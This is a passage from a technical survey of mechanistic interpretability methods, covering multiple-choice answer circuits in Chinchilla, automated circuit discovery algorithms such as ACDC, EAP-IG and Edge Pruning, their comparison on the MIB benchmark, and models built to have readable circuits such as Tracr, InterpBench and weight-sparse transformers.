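### The "Nth item" hypothesis

The team next asked what information the correct letter heads use to match the right answer to its letter. A head's attention depends on the dot product of its query, here at the last token, and the key at each earlier token. Over 1,024 prompts, the researchers split each query q and key k into its average and the remainder that varies, written δ:

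q · k = q_avg · k_avg + q_δ · k_avg + q_avg · k_δ + q_δ · k_δ.

Only the last term contained significant information about which letter was correct. The team then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the varying parts. Three directions captured 65–80% of the variation. Patching attention patterns calculated from these three directions alone had the same effect as patching those calculated from the full vectors.

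The keys for A, B, C and D form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron when plotted in three dimensions, and the queries for each correct letter point towards the matching cluster. Four points always fit in three dimensions, so this compression would be expected if the heads distinguish four options and little else. The plot doesn't show whether the heads distinguish the options by letter or by position, because a cluster could stand for "the letter B" or for "the second item in a list", and on ordinary prompts B is always the second item.

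Lieberum and colleagues guessed that it was the second and tested this by changing the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between answers with semicolons or full stops made no significant difference, nor did removing the introductory sentence. But when the answers were relabelled with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, the three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the penalty for giving the correct letter a low probability). They should have worked as well as before if they encoded only an item's place in the list. The keys and queries still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter, which weakened the match between them. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

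The heads thus appear to combine a general signal for the item's position with one tied to the familiar letters. A reply to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Nanda's post announcing the paper, offers the explanation that if the second option in the training data is always labelled B, training doesn't force the model to separate position from letter.

The researchers also described what the heads do in a few lines of pseudocode: get each item's number, find the item whose number matches the correct number, and raise the logit of its label. They warn that this is only a first approximation and may not predict what happens with labels such as 1, 2, C, D. A safety researcher would most want the explanation to hold on such unusual inputs.

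### What scaled and what it cost

Locating the final components scaled well. One calculation ranked 5,200 components, and patching confirmed that the top 45 account for the answer. Explaining them still took slow, repeated guessing and testing, which only partly explained even the best-studied group of heads.

Lieberum and colleagues call the manual work "very labor intensive" but report neither working hours nor computing time. Nanda, who advised on the project, describes it as a "many month manual slog" and the software engineering as a "massive infra pain". One of the seven authors did most of the experiments, and another extensively redesigned code written for small models so it could handle large ones. Building examples probably took little time because the questions already existed. Nanda guesses that explanations are messy at every scale. If so, researchers might as well study small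 models, where experiments run faster. The team did not go on to use the circuit to change Chinchilla's behaviour.

### Multiple-choice circuits since 2023

Chinchilla is not publicly available, so outside researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in open models instead of retesting the original result. Their work supports the idea that models find the answer's position first and then its letter. Mueller and colleagues tested this by copying only the position signal from one question into another with different labels. If the idea is right, the model should output the label at the copied position. On school science questions, this happened 84% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 88% in Gemma 2 2B. Both figures are for the best layer and use directions trained for the purpose.

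*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) relabelled answers as Q, Z, R and X. Olmo 7B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only in late layers. Chinchilla might need a similar late correction, which would help explain why the correct letter heads do worse on random capitals. Unlike the letter-specific MLP blocks in Chinchilla, those in Olmo raised the scores of all the answer letters together, and attention heads selected between them.

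A model may also choose its answer earlier than an analysis of the last token can detect. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B. The classifiers could identify the position of the winning answer as soon as the model had processed the last option, but they could identify its letter only near the end of the prompt. Patching the early signal had almost no effect on the output, however, so the model may not use it, at least not in that form.

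Two studies address a question that Lieberum and colleagues left open, which is how heads such as L24 H18 find the right text. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to select heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found some whose queries encode a criterion such as "is a fruit". Copying these queries into a prompt that asked for something else made the model pick the fruit from the new list 86% of the time. Multiple-choice tasks used mostly the same heads. The heads mattered much less when the question came before the list, as in MMLU. In that case the model seems to mark matching items as it reads them.

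In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) explained more of the mechanism and used it to make models harder to mislead. In four families of open models, they found heads that attend to the end of an option's text and copy which option it is, much as the content gatherers do. A single direction in the option's representation largely controls where these heads attend, and persuasive text in the prompt can shift their attention towards a wrong answer. Training a small correction to one or two heads per model raised accuracy under persuasion from 49–68% to 75–90% and left about 95% of answers to ordinary questions unchanged. The correction was less precise on a second task, choosing the best web source for a query, where it also changed 18–32% of the choices the models made without manipulation. The experiments took about 195 GPU-hours in total.

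## Automating the search for connections

Lieberum and colleagues could rank Chinchilla's last components with a single calculation, but they traced the connections between components by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated this tracing, and later methods reduced the number of model runs it required from thousands to a few, mostly by estimating the results of patching.

### The greater-than task

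Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17, since a war cannot end before it starts. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out a circuit for this behaviour by hand in 2023, and it has since been a standard test for search algorithms. The score, called the probability difference, is the total probability the model gives to endings from 18 to 99 minus the total for 00 to 17. For example, a model that puts 90% on valid years and 6% on invalid ones scores 84%. GPT-2 small also scored 84% on the sample that Conmy and colleagues used.

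The corrupted prompt changes only the start year, to 1501. Almost any ending is now valid, so the model can correctly predict "05" or "12".

In the circuit found by hand, early components respond to the "17", attention heads in the middle layers pick out the value of the year, and late MLPs raise the logits of years above it. Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction of this circuit scored 72% when everything else was corrupted.

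### ACDC, one edge at a time

The algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), needs the model's graph G, the prompts, their corrupted partners and a threshold τ. On the greater-than task it runs as follows:

1. Set the candidate circuit H equal to the whole graph G. Run the model on the 1501 prompts and store every activation.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the input last.
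3. Take the next component v in that order.
4. Take each component w that feeds v, starting with the latest layers.
5. Cut the edge from w to v temporarily, so that v receives w's stored output from the 1501 prompt. Call the result H_new.
6. Test whether D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ.
7. If so, the edge made little difference, and the cut becomes permanent. Otherwise the edge stays.
8. After the last edge, return H.

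D is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the candidate circuit's, averaged over the prompts:

D(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log( p_G(t) / p_H(t) ),

summed over every token t that could come next. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the candidate circuit already diverges from the model by 0.050. Cutting the edge from MLP block 3 to the output raises this to 0.052, so the edge goes. Cutting the edge from MLP block 10 raises it to 0.300, so that edge stays.

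The sixth step compares H_new with the current circuit rather than the full model, so small losses can add up. A hundred cuts that each add 0.005 to the divergence would all pass, and the final circuit would diverge from the full model by 0.5. The order of the tests can matter too. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC cuts the one it tests first and keeps the other, so the circuit is faithful but incomplete.

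### How well ACDC recovers known circuits

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they cover all five of its component types. These edges form a path from the first MLP block through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLP blocks.

This is the best-known result for ACDC, but ACDC recovered about a quarter of the 262 edges in the rebuilt hand-found circuit. When rebuilding that circuit, Conmy and colleagues chose to keep only the connections into the queries of the middle heads that came from early MLP blocks, because the full set in the original would have made up over half of the edges. The run also used the probability difference instead of the KL test, with a threshold of 0.01585, and that measure did badly across other thresholds.

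To compare settings, the researchers varied the threshold and each time recorded the share of hand-found edges that ACDC kept and the share of other edges that it kept by mistake. The area under the curve that these two rates trace (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. In the table's docstring task, a four-layer model completes variable names in Python documentation.

| Task | KL test, corrupted values | Task's own measure, corrupted values | KL test, zeros |
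|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

When ACDC used probability difference as its metric, it scored below chance on the greater-than task, partly because the researchers joined the points on the curve pessimistically. Replacing activations with zeros worsened the results on all three tasks, but it was the only method that recovered the circuits perfectly in two tiny models whose circuits were known in advance. No setting was best in every case, and researchers studying a new behaviour have no hand-found circuit to help them choose one.

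On the indirect object task, ACDC returned only nine of the original 26 heads and missed the negative name movers. When it optimised the logit difference, it did not find them at any threshold, which makes sense because cutting a head that pushes against the right answer improves the score. When it used KL divergence, it found them only at a threshold low enough to keep 443 edges, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. Those extra heads could be errors or parts of the circuit that the original analysis missed. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones, so agreement with them is limited evidence that ACDC found the right circuit.

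### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating the effect of each cut from gradients. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), treats the measure m as a function of the value e that travels along one edge. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

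m(e_corrupted) ≈ m(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂m/∂e.

The last term estimates how much the measure changes when the edge carries its corrupted value. In the notation used earlier for faithfulness, the score of the edge from u to v is

score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇_v m,

where ∇_v m is the gradient of the measure with respect to the input of v. Suppose a head writes (2, 1) on the 1517 prompt and (0.5, 1) on the 1501 prompt, and the gradient at a late MLP block's input is (0.04, −0.03). The difference is (−1.5, 0), so the score is −0.06. EAP predicts that corrupting this edge will lower the probability difference by six percentage points.

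One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives every z′(u), and one on the clean prompt gives every z(u). One backward pass gives the gradient at every component's input. Scoring each edge then takes only a multiplication of two vectors. The user ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps as many of the top edges as they want.

EAP recovered hand-found edges better than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with the KL test did better on the third. This surprised Syed and colleagues because EAP's individual estimates are poor. On the docstring task, its scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27), and the fitted line suggests that EAP overstates effects by a factor of about two. EAP's ranking can still be useful despite such errors if the important edges score near the top. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP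 had kept improved the result further, since ACDC then had far fewer edges to test.

### Where the gradient misleads

A gradient describes only what happens very close to the clean prompt. On the greater-than task, the probability of a valid year may be so close to 1 that a small change to one edge barely affects it, even though replacing the edge's value entirely would lower it substantially. This problem is called saturation. In a simplified model, the probability of a valid year is 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is a signal that falls from 6 on the clean prompt to −1 on the corrupted one. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a drop of 0.729. At s = 6, however, the slope is 0.0025. Multiplying this by the change of 7 predicts a drop of only 0.017, so EAP would rank an essential edge among the unimportant ones.

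EAP fails more completely with KL divergence. When nothing has been cut, the candidate circuit is the full model, so the divergence on the clean prompt is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so every edge scores zero. EAP therefore can't use the measure that worked best for ACDC.

Hanna and colleagues address both problems with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients, a technique first used to score input words. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend and averages the results:

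score(u,v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/n) Σ ∇_v m( x′ + (k/n)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to n,

where x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. In the simplified model, five steps put s at 0.4, 1.8, 3.2, 4.6 and 6. The average slope is 0.082, which predicts a drop of 0.577. That is still short of the true 0.729, but it is large enough to put the edge near the top. The KL divergence works too, because the gradient is not zero on the blended prompts. The blends are artificial, though. An embedding halfway between "17" and "01" corresponds to no text the model has ever read.

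On six tasks in GPT-2 small, including greater-than, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on several. Hanna and colleagues also found that a circuit can share most of its components with one found by hand and still be unfaithful. This weakens the earlier comparisons, which judged EAP and ACDC by such overlap.

A variant of EAP-IG blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, instead of the embeddings. It needs more compute because the number of passes grows with the number of layers.

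Other researchers have changed how the gradient is calculated. AtP*, from János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), addresses saturation in attention. When it scores a query or a key, it recomputes the head's attention pattern with the corrupted value instead of estimating the change from the slope. RelP (2025) uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as attribution patching, but replaces some of the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to the inputs. For example, at a nonlinear function it can use the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. On 100 indirect object prompts in each of eight models, RelP's estimates were closer to the true effects than those from attribution patching, particularly for MLP blocks and the residual stream. EAP-IG and RelP can pick different edges for the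 same task.

### Learning which edges to keep

All these gradient methods score each edge as if the others stayed intact. Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, optimizes all the edges together. During training, it lets the switch i(u,v) from the faithfulness test take values between 0 and 1, so a component might receive 70% of one edge's clean value and 30% of its corrupted value. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the mask, which has one number per edge. The training objective penalizes both differences from the full model's predictions and edges that remain. At the end, the method rounds every number to 0 or 1.

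On the greater-than task, Edge Pruning can keep an edge that matters only in combination with another, because the loss reflects both at once. It also optimises faithfulness directly, whereas EAP scores edges and keeps the top ones, which may not form a faithful circuit. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, list three drawbacks of Edge Pruning: training can settle on a local optimum, each step needs a backward pass, and the mask needs a number for every candidate edge. They note that it has nevertheless been run on CodeLlama 13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

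### What the computation comes to

The number of edges grows much faster than the number of components. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads with three inputs each, and each of these 36 inputs has an edge from the embedding and from each of the 13 components in every earlier layer. That makes 31,320 edges over 12 layers. The inputs to the MLP blocks add 1,014 and the output adds 157, for a total of 32,491.

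Larger models have far more edges. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the same arithmetic gives about 1.6 million edges, or about 0.8 million if keys and values that several heads share count only once.

| Method | Passes for each batch of prompts | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
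| ACDC | Up to 1 forward per edge | Up to 32,491 | Up to 1.6 million |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| EAP-IG on embeddings, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 11 | 11 |
| EAP-IG on activations, 5 steps | In proportion to steps × layers | About 60 | About 160 |
| Edge Pruning | 1 forward, 1 backward per training step | Depends on the length of training | Depends on the length of training |

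ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the compute it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which overstates it, but it is still too fast for large models.

In practice, ACDC needs fewer passes than there are edges, probably because once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its incoming edges can no longer affect the output. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counted 4,383 passes on the greater-than task and 11,918 on the indirect object task. Conmy and colleagues report that finding their indirect object circuit took eight minutes on one A100 GPU, using 50 prompts from a single template and a coarser graph that does not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. On Llama 3.1 8B, the coarser graph would have almost 50 times as many edges and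 each pass would take about 70 times as much computation, so the eight-minute run would take two to three weeks on the same hardware.

### How the methods rank on MIB

By 2024, researchers had tested most of these methods on different tasks, with different ablations and metrics. Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare them under the same conditions. It fixes the models, the prompts and the corrupted version of each prompt, and it has a private test set that outsiders can use only by submitting their circuits. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. MIB includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

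The area under the faithfulness curve is called CPR (circuit performance ratio; higher is better), and the area between the curve and 1 is called CMD (circuit–model distance; 0 is best). The table shows CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B |
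|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG on embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |

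EAP-IG on embeddings did best on average across both scores, but plain EAP beat it on some tasks in Llama. UGS (uniform gradient sampling), a method related to Edge Pruning, came close on the small models but ran out of memory on the larger ones. Circuits built from whole components did badly, partly because including a component adds all its outgoing edges, so the circuit grows quickly.

Surprisingly, EAP-IG did far better on Qwen than exact patching, the method it approximates. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it was so slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also point out that the exact effect of cutting one edge does not perfectly predict what happens when thousands are cut at once. If so, a better approximation to patching will not necessarily find better circuits.

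A circuit can have a high CPR and still describe the model poorly. EAP-IG's circuits for indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B had a CPR of 3.20, meaning that across circuit sizes they favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the whole model does. CMD penalises that excess, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that it also penalises methods for scoring components correctly. A method that correctly gives a negative name mover a high score will include it in the smallest circuits, where it lowers faithfulness.

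RelP was not in the original comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, where it had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

The organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop turned MIB into a competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight circuit methods from three teams, most of which build on existing scores:

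- Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG's scores as the starting mask for Edge Pruning, so that training would converge faster. Combining all four raised CPR on indirect objects in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43.
- Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge could help on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. They recomputed the scores on many resamples and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This gave some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 on indirect objects in Qwen, but on multiple choice in Llama it scored 0.45 against EAP's 0.09.
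- Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method reached a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen, not far from random.

On CMD, the winning margins were often 0.01 or 0.02, in cases where EAP-IG already scored close to zero. Llama's results on the science questions left more room for improvement, but few of the new methods were tested there.

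Results for edges may not hold for individual heads and neurons. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) compared methods for selecting these units by measuring how much ablating the selected units hurt performance. On a task where GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, ablating about 35 units chosen by exact patching cut accuracy by 55% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Two estimates that need less compute failed almost completely on this test. Ablating a similar number of units chosen by attribution patching cut accuracy by 0.2%, and with integrated gradients the cut was 2%. Ablating the units chosen by the paper's own method, a learned mask, cut accuracy by 97.5%.

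### Reusing a search and avoiding interventions

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning all start from scratch for each new behaviour. In MechRL, Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single policy to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. At each step, the policy receives the remaining edges, their EAP-IG scores and the circuit's current faithfulness. It can then cut up to 30 edges at once, cut every edge leaving one component, or stop. The reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls sharply if faithfulness drops below a target. Training covered twelve behaviours: four versions each of the greater-than, indirect-object and docstring tasks.

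The policy, with its weights frozen, found circuits for seven behaviours it had not been trained on, including subject–verb agreement and country capitals. When earlier researchers had identified the components responsible for a behaviour, the policy's circuit contained most or all of them. Some of the policy's circuits were only moderately faithful, so Khadka also trained it briefly on each new behaviour.

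| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (passes) | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges (passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Indirect objects | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 (2,539) |

All of these circuits score at least 0.9 on a measure of faithfulness based on KL divergence. EAP-IG needs by far the least compute, and on greater-than its circuit is nearly as small as ACDC's. On other behaviours it needs many more edges, and for some it never reached 0.9 even with 3,000.

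The passes listed for MechRL exclude its training, which took about 600,000. Over Khadka's ten behaviours, ACDC averaged about 8,300 passes and the frozen policy about 2,500, so the policy would have to be used on roughly a hundred behaviours to save as many passes as its training took. The extra training takes about 40,000 more passes per behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs for its full search. Khadka does not claim an overall saving, and the policy also depends on EAP-IG to narrow the graph to 3,000 edges first. The result does show that some pruning skill carries over from one behaviour to another.

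CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, does away with interventions during the search. It runs the model once on a set of prompts, stores the activations, and then predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components with a linear regression:

minimise ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

X holds the activations, and each entry of A is the strength of one possible connection. The second term, the lasso penalty, sets weak connections to exactly zero. The nonzero entries are the circuit's edges. Connections may run only from earlier parts of the model to later ones.

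On 16 small test models with known circuits and one indirect object circuit, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per case on an A100, compared with 33.7 for EAP and 49.1 for EAP-IG. It averaged 3.16 errors (missing or superfluous edges) per circuit, compared with 3.61 for EAP and 2.98 for EAP-IG. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing edges.

Regression is faster, but its edges show only that two components vary together, which they can do without one affecting the other. When Yin and colleagues applied the method to features in GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". They attribute the link to a coincidence in the data, where the two often occur in the same sentences. Anyone using such a circuit to change a model would still have to test its edges by patching. The speed is most useful for features, because there are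 too many pairs of them to test each one by intervention.

### The work that remains manual

A search that takes seconds still needs a task dataset. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used EAP-IG to study how four models predict whether a living agent or an inanimate cause comes next. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for someone like a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for something like a light. Existing datasets had no suitable pairs, so they asked a language model for combinations of nouns and verbs, checked each set by hand and generated 20,000 pairs. Filtering by a second language model's plausibility ratings left 16,305. Of these, 9,532 had nouns and verbs that were single tokens in all four models. Each model showed the expected preference on only 4,300 to 4,734 of those, and the search used 500 pairs.

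Because no single next word is correct, the researchers compared several measures before choosing the average logit of about 450 animate nouns minus the average of about as many inanimate ones. They set the threshold at 85% faithfulness, which required 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models. A different measure or threshold would have given different circuits, as it did for ACDC.

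People also have to explain the edges. Zheng and colleagues observe that current methods for this rely heavily on subjective judgement. Their system automates a coarse version of the job by sorting components into those that transform information and those that mostly pass it on. In the indirect object circuit, it puts name movers in the first group and S-inhibition heads in the second, but these labels don't show that name movers copy "Mary" or that S-inhibition heads steer attention away from "John". ACDC's 68 edges show that late MLP blocks matter for the greater-than task, but Hanna, Liu and Variengien had to examine those blocks to learn that they favour later years.

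## Models built so that their circuits can be read

Even after a fast search, researchers still have to explain the circuit they found, usually with no certain answer to check it against. Some avoid these problems by building a different kind of model. They either write a program and turn it into a transformer, so they know the circuit in advance, or train a language model with so few connections that people can read the circuits it learns. This moves much of the work from analysis to construction, but results from such models may not apply to ordinary ones.

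### Tracr: from program to transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. "Select" determines which positions each position reads from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Together they make up an attention head.

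Three lines of RASP compute the running fraction of "x" tokens, the program that Miller and colleagues used to compare kinds of ablation. On the input "x a c x" they work as follows:

| Line of the program | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP block |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Attention pattern of one head |
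| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Output of the same head |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations, showing which ones use the results of others.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are fixed.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head. An MLP block for a variable with separate categories works as a lookup table.
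4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Reserve separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and connect the parts.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input token, its position and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The circuit consists of one MLP block and one head. The model has another attention layer and another MLP layer, which do nothing and exist only because the two layer types must alternate.

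Trained transformers are much less tidy than compiled ones. They represent more concepts in the residual stream than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, whereas Tracr reserves dimensions for a variable even in layers that never use it. Most weights and activations in a compiled model are also exactly zero, which probably helps explain ACDC's perfect results with zero ablation on two compiled models. Because of these differences, Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

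They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The fraction program still worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting program also kept almost perfect accuracy but worked differently. The original used a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed version seemed to store the place as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the model exactly, as compiling is meant to ensure.

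### InterpBench: training a model to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new transformer to follow the compiled one. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no part in the program. The researchers assign each step of the program to a component and then train the model on three requirements. Suppose the input is "x a c x", and a second input, "a x x c", supplies replacement values:

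1. **Swap a component in the circuit.** Give the MLP block that computes `is_x` its output on the second input. The same swap in the program changes `is_x` to 0, 1, 1, 0 and the fractions to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The transformer must output these fractions too.
2. **Swap a component outside the circuit.** The program has no corresponding step, so the answer must stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.
3. **Swap nothing.** The answer must again be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

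An earlier method, interchange intervention training, imposed only the first and third requirements. In models trained that way, components outside the circuit often contributed to the answer. Gupta and colleagues added the second requirement and call the result strict interchange intervention training. In their fraction model, swapping either circuit component changed the answer every time, while swapping any other component changed it at most 9% of the time. The model's weights are also distributed much more like those of a normally trained model, with a KL divergence of 0.16 between the two distributions, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

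Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The 16 models used in the main evaluation each needed 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, but nobody had to label them because the compiled model supplies the answers. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the rest came from an existing collection.

Gupta and colleagues then tested how well five discovery methods recover the known edges, using the area under the curve (AUC) described earlier. Two of the methods use subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over nodes or edges much as Edge Pruning does. The table shows how often a randomly drawn AUC from ACDC would be higher than one drawn from each of the other methods.

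| ACDC compared with | ACDC higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.099 |
| Learned mask over edges | 54% | 0.028 |
| Learned mask over nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, and plain EAP was clearly the worst. The known circuits allowed a sharper comparison than the hand-found circuits used by Conmy and colleagues, who had been unable to separate ACDC from node masks. But on a program that checks whether each word's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

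The known circuits are also inexact. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the fraction model's circuit at once, none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% were within 0.1. The models that output categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Training had swapped components outside the circuit one at a time, so those components could still contribute a constant or compensate for one another. To discourage this, training for most of the 69 models added later swaps a random half of the outside components together.

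Models with known circuits can reveal errors that tests of behaviour miss. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces a model's MLP blocks with more readable features. In a small model of Boolean logic, the tool could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step shortcuts. The output still matched, so the researchers could see the error only because they knew the real circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) turned InterpBench into a test for AI agents that explain circuits.

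### Weight-sparse transformers

A compiler can't produce a language model, because nobody can write the program for one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead let training find the algorithm but restricted its form. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector). The OpenAI team forced most of these connections to zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

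After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. The models started dense, and the share of weights kept usually shrank over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. The researchers also limited activations, allowing about one in four to be nonzero. They trained the models on Python code generated by earlier OpenAI models.

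To extract circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. Their nodes are much smaller than heads and MLP blocks: a node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Attach a switch to every node. Turning it off mean-ablates the node, with averages taken over the training data.
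2. Train the switches, with the model's weights frozen, to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays on.
3. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.
4. Repeat with other settings, because the result depends heavily on them. The researchers ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task.

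### The circuit that closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello`, the right continuation is a double quote and a closing bracket. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, and it works in two stages:

- **Detect and classify.** Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it signals that there is one. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
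- **Find and copy.** A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type. A positive value leads to a double quote, and a negative value to a single one.

This explains the behaviour down to individual weights, whereas Wang and colleagues could only describe what whole heads do. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, nine of which belong to the circuit. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit by following the weights, without a task dataset. They think this would be hard for the other two circuits they explained. In the circuit for counting nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges, and parts left out of the simplified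 account add 1,217 more.

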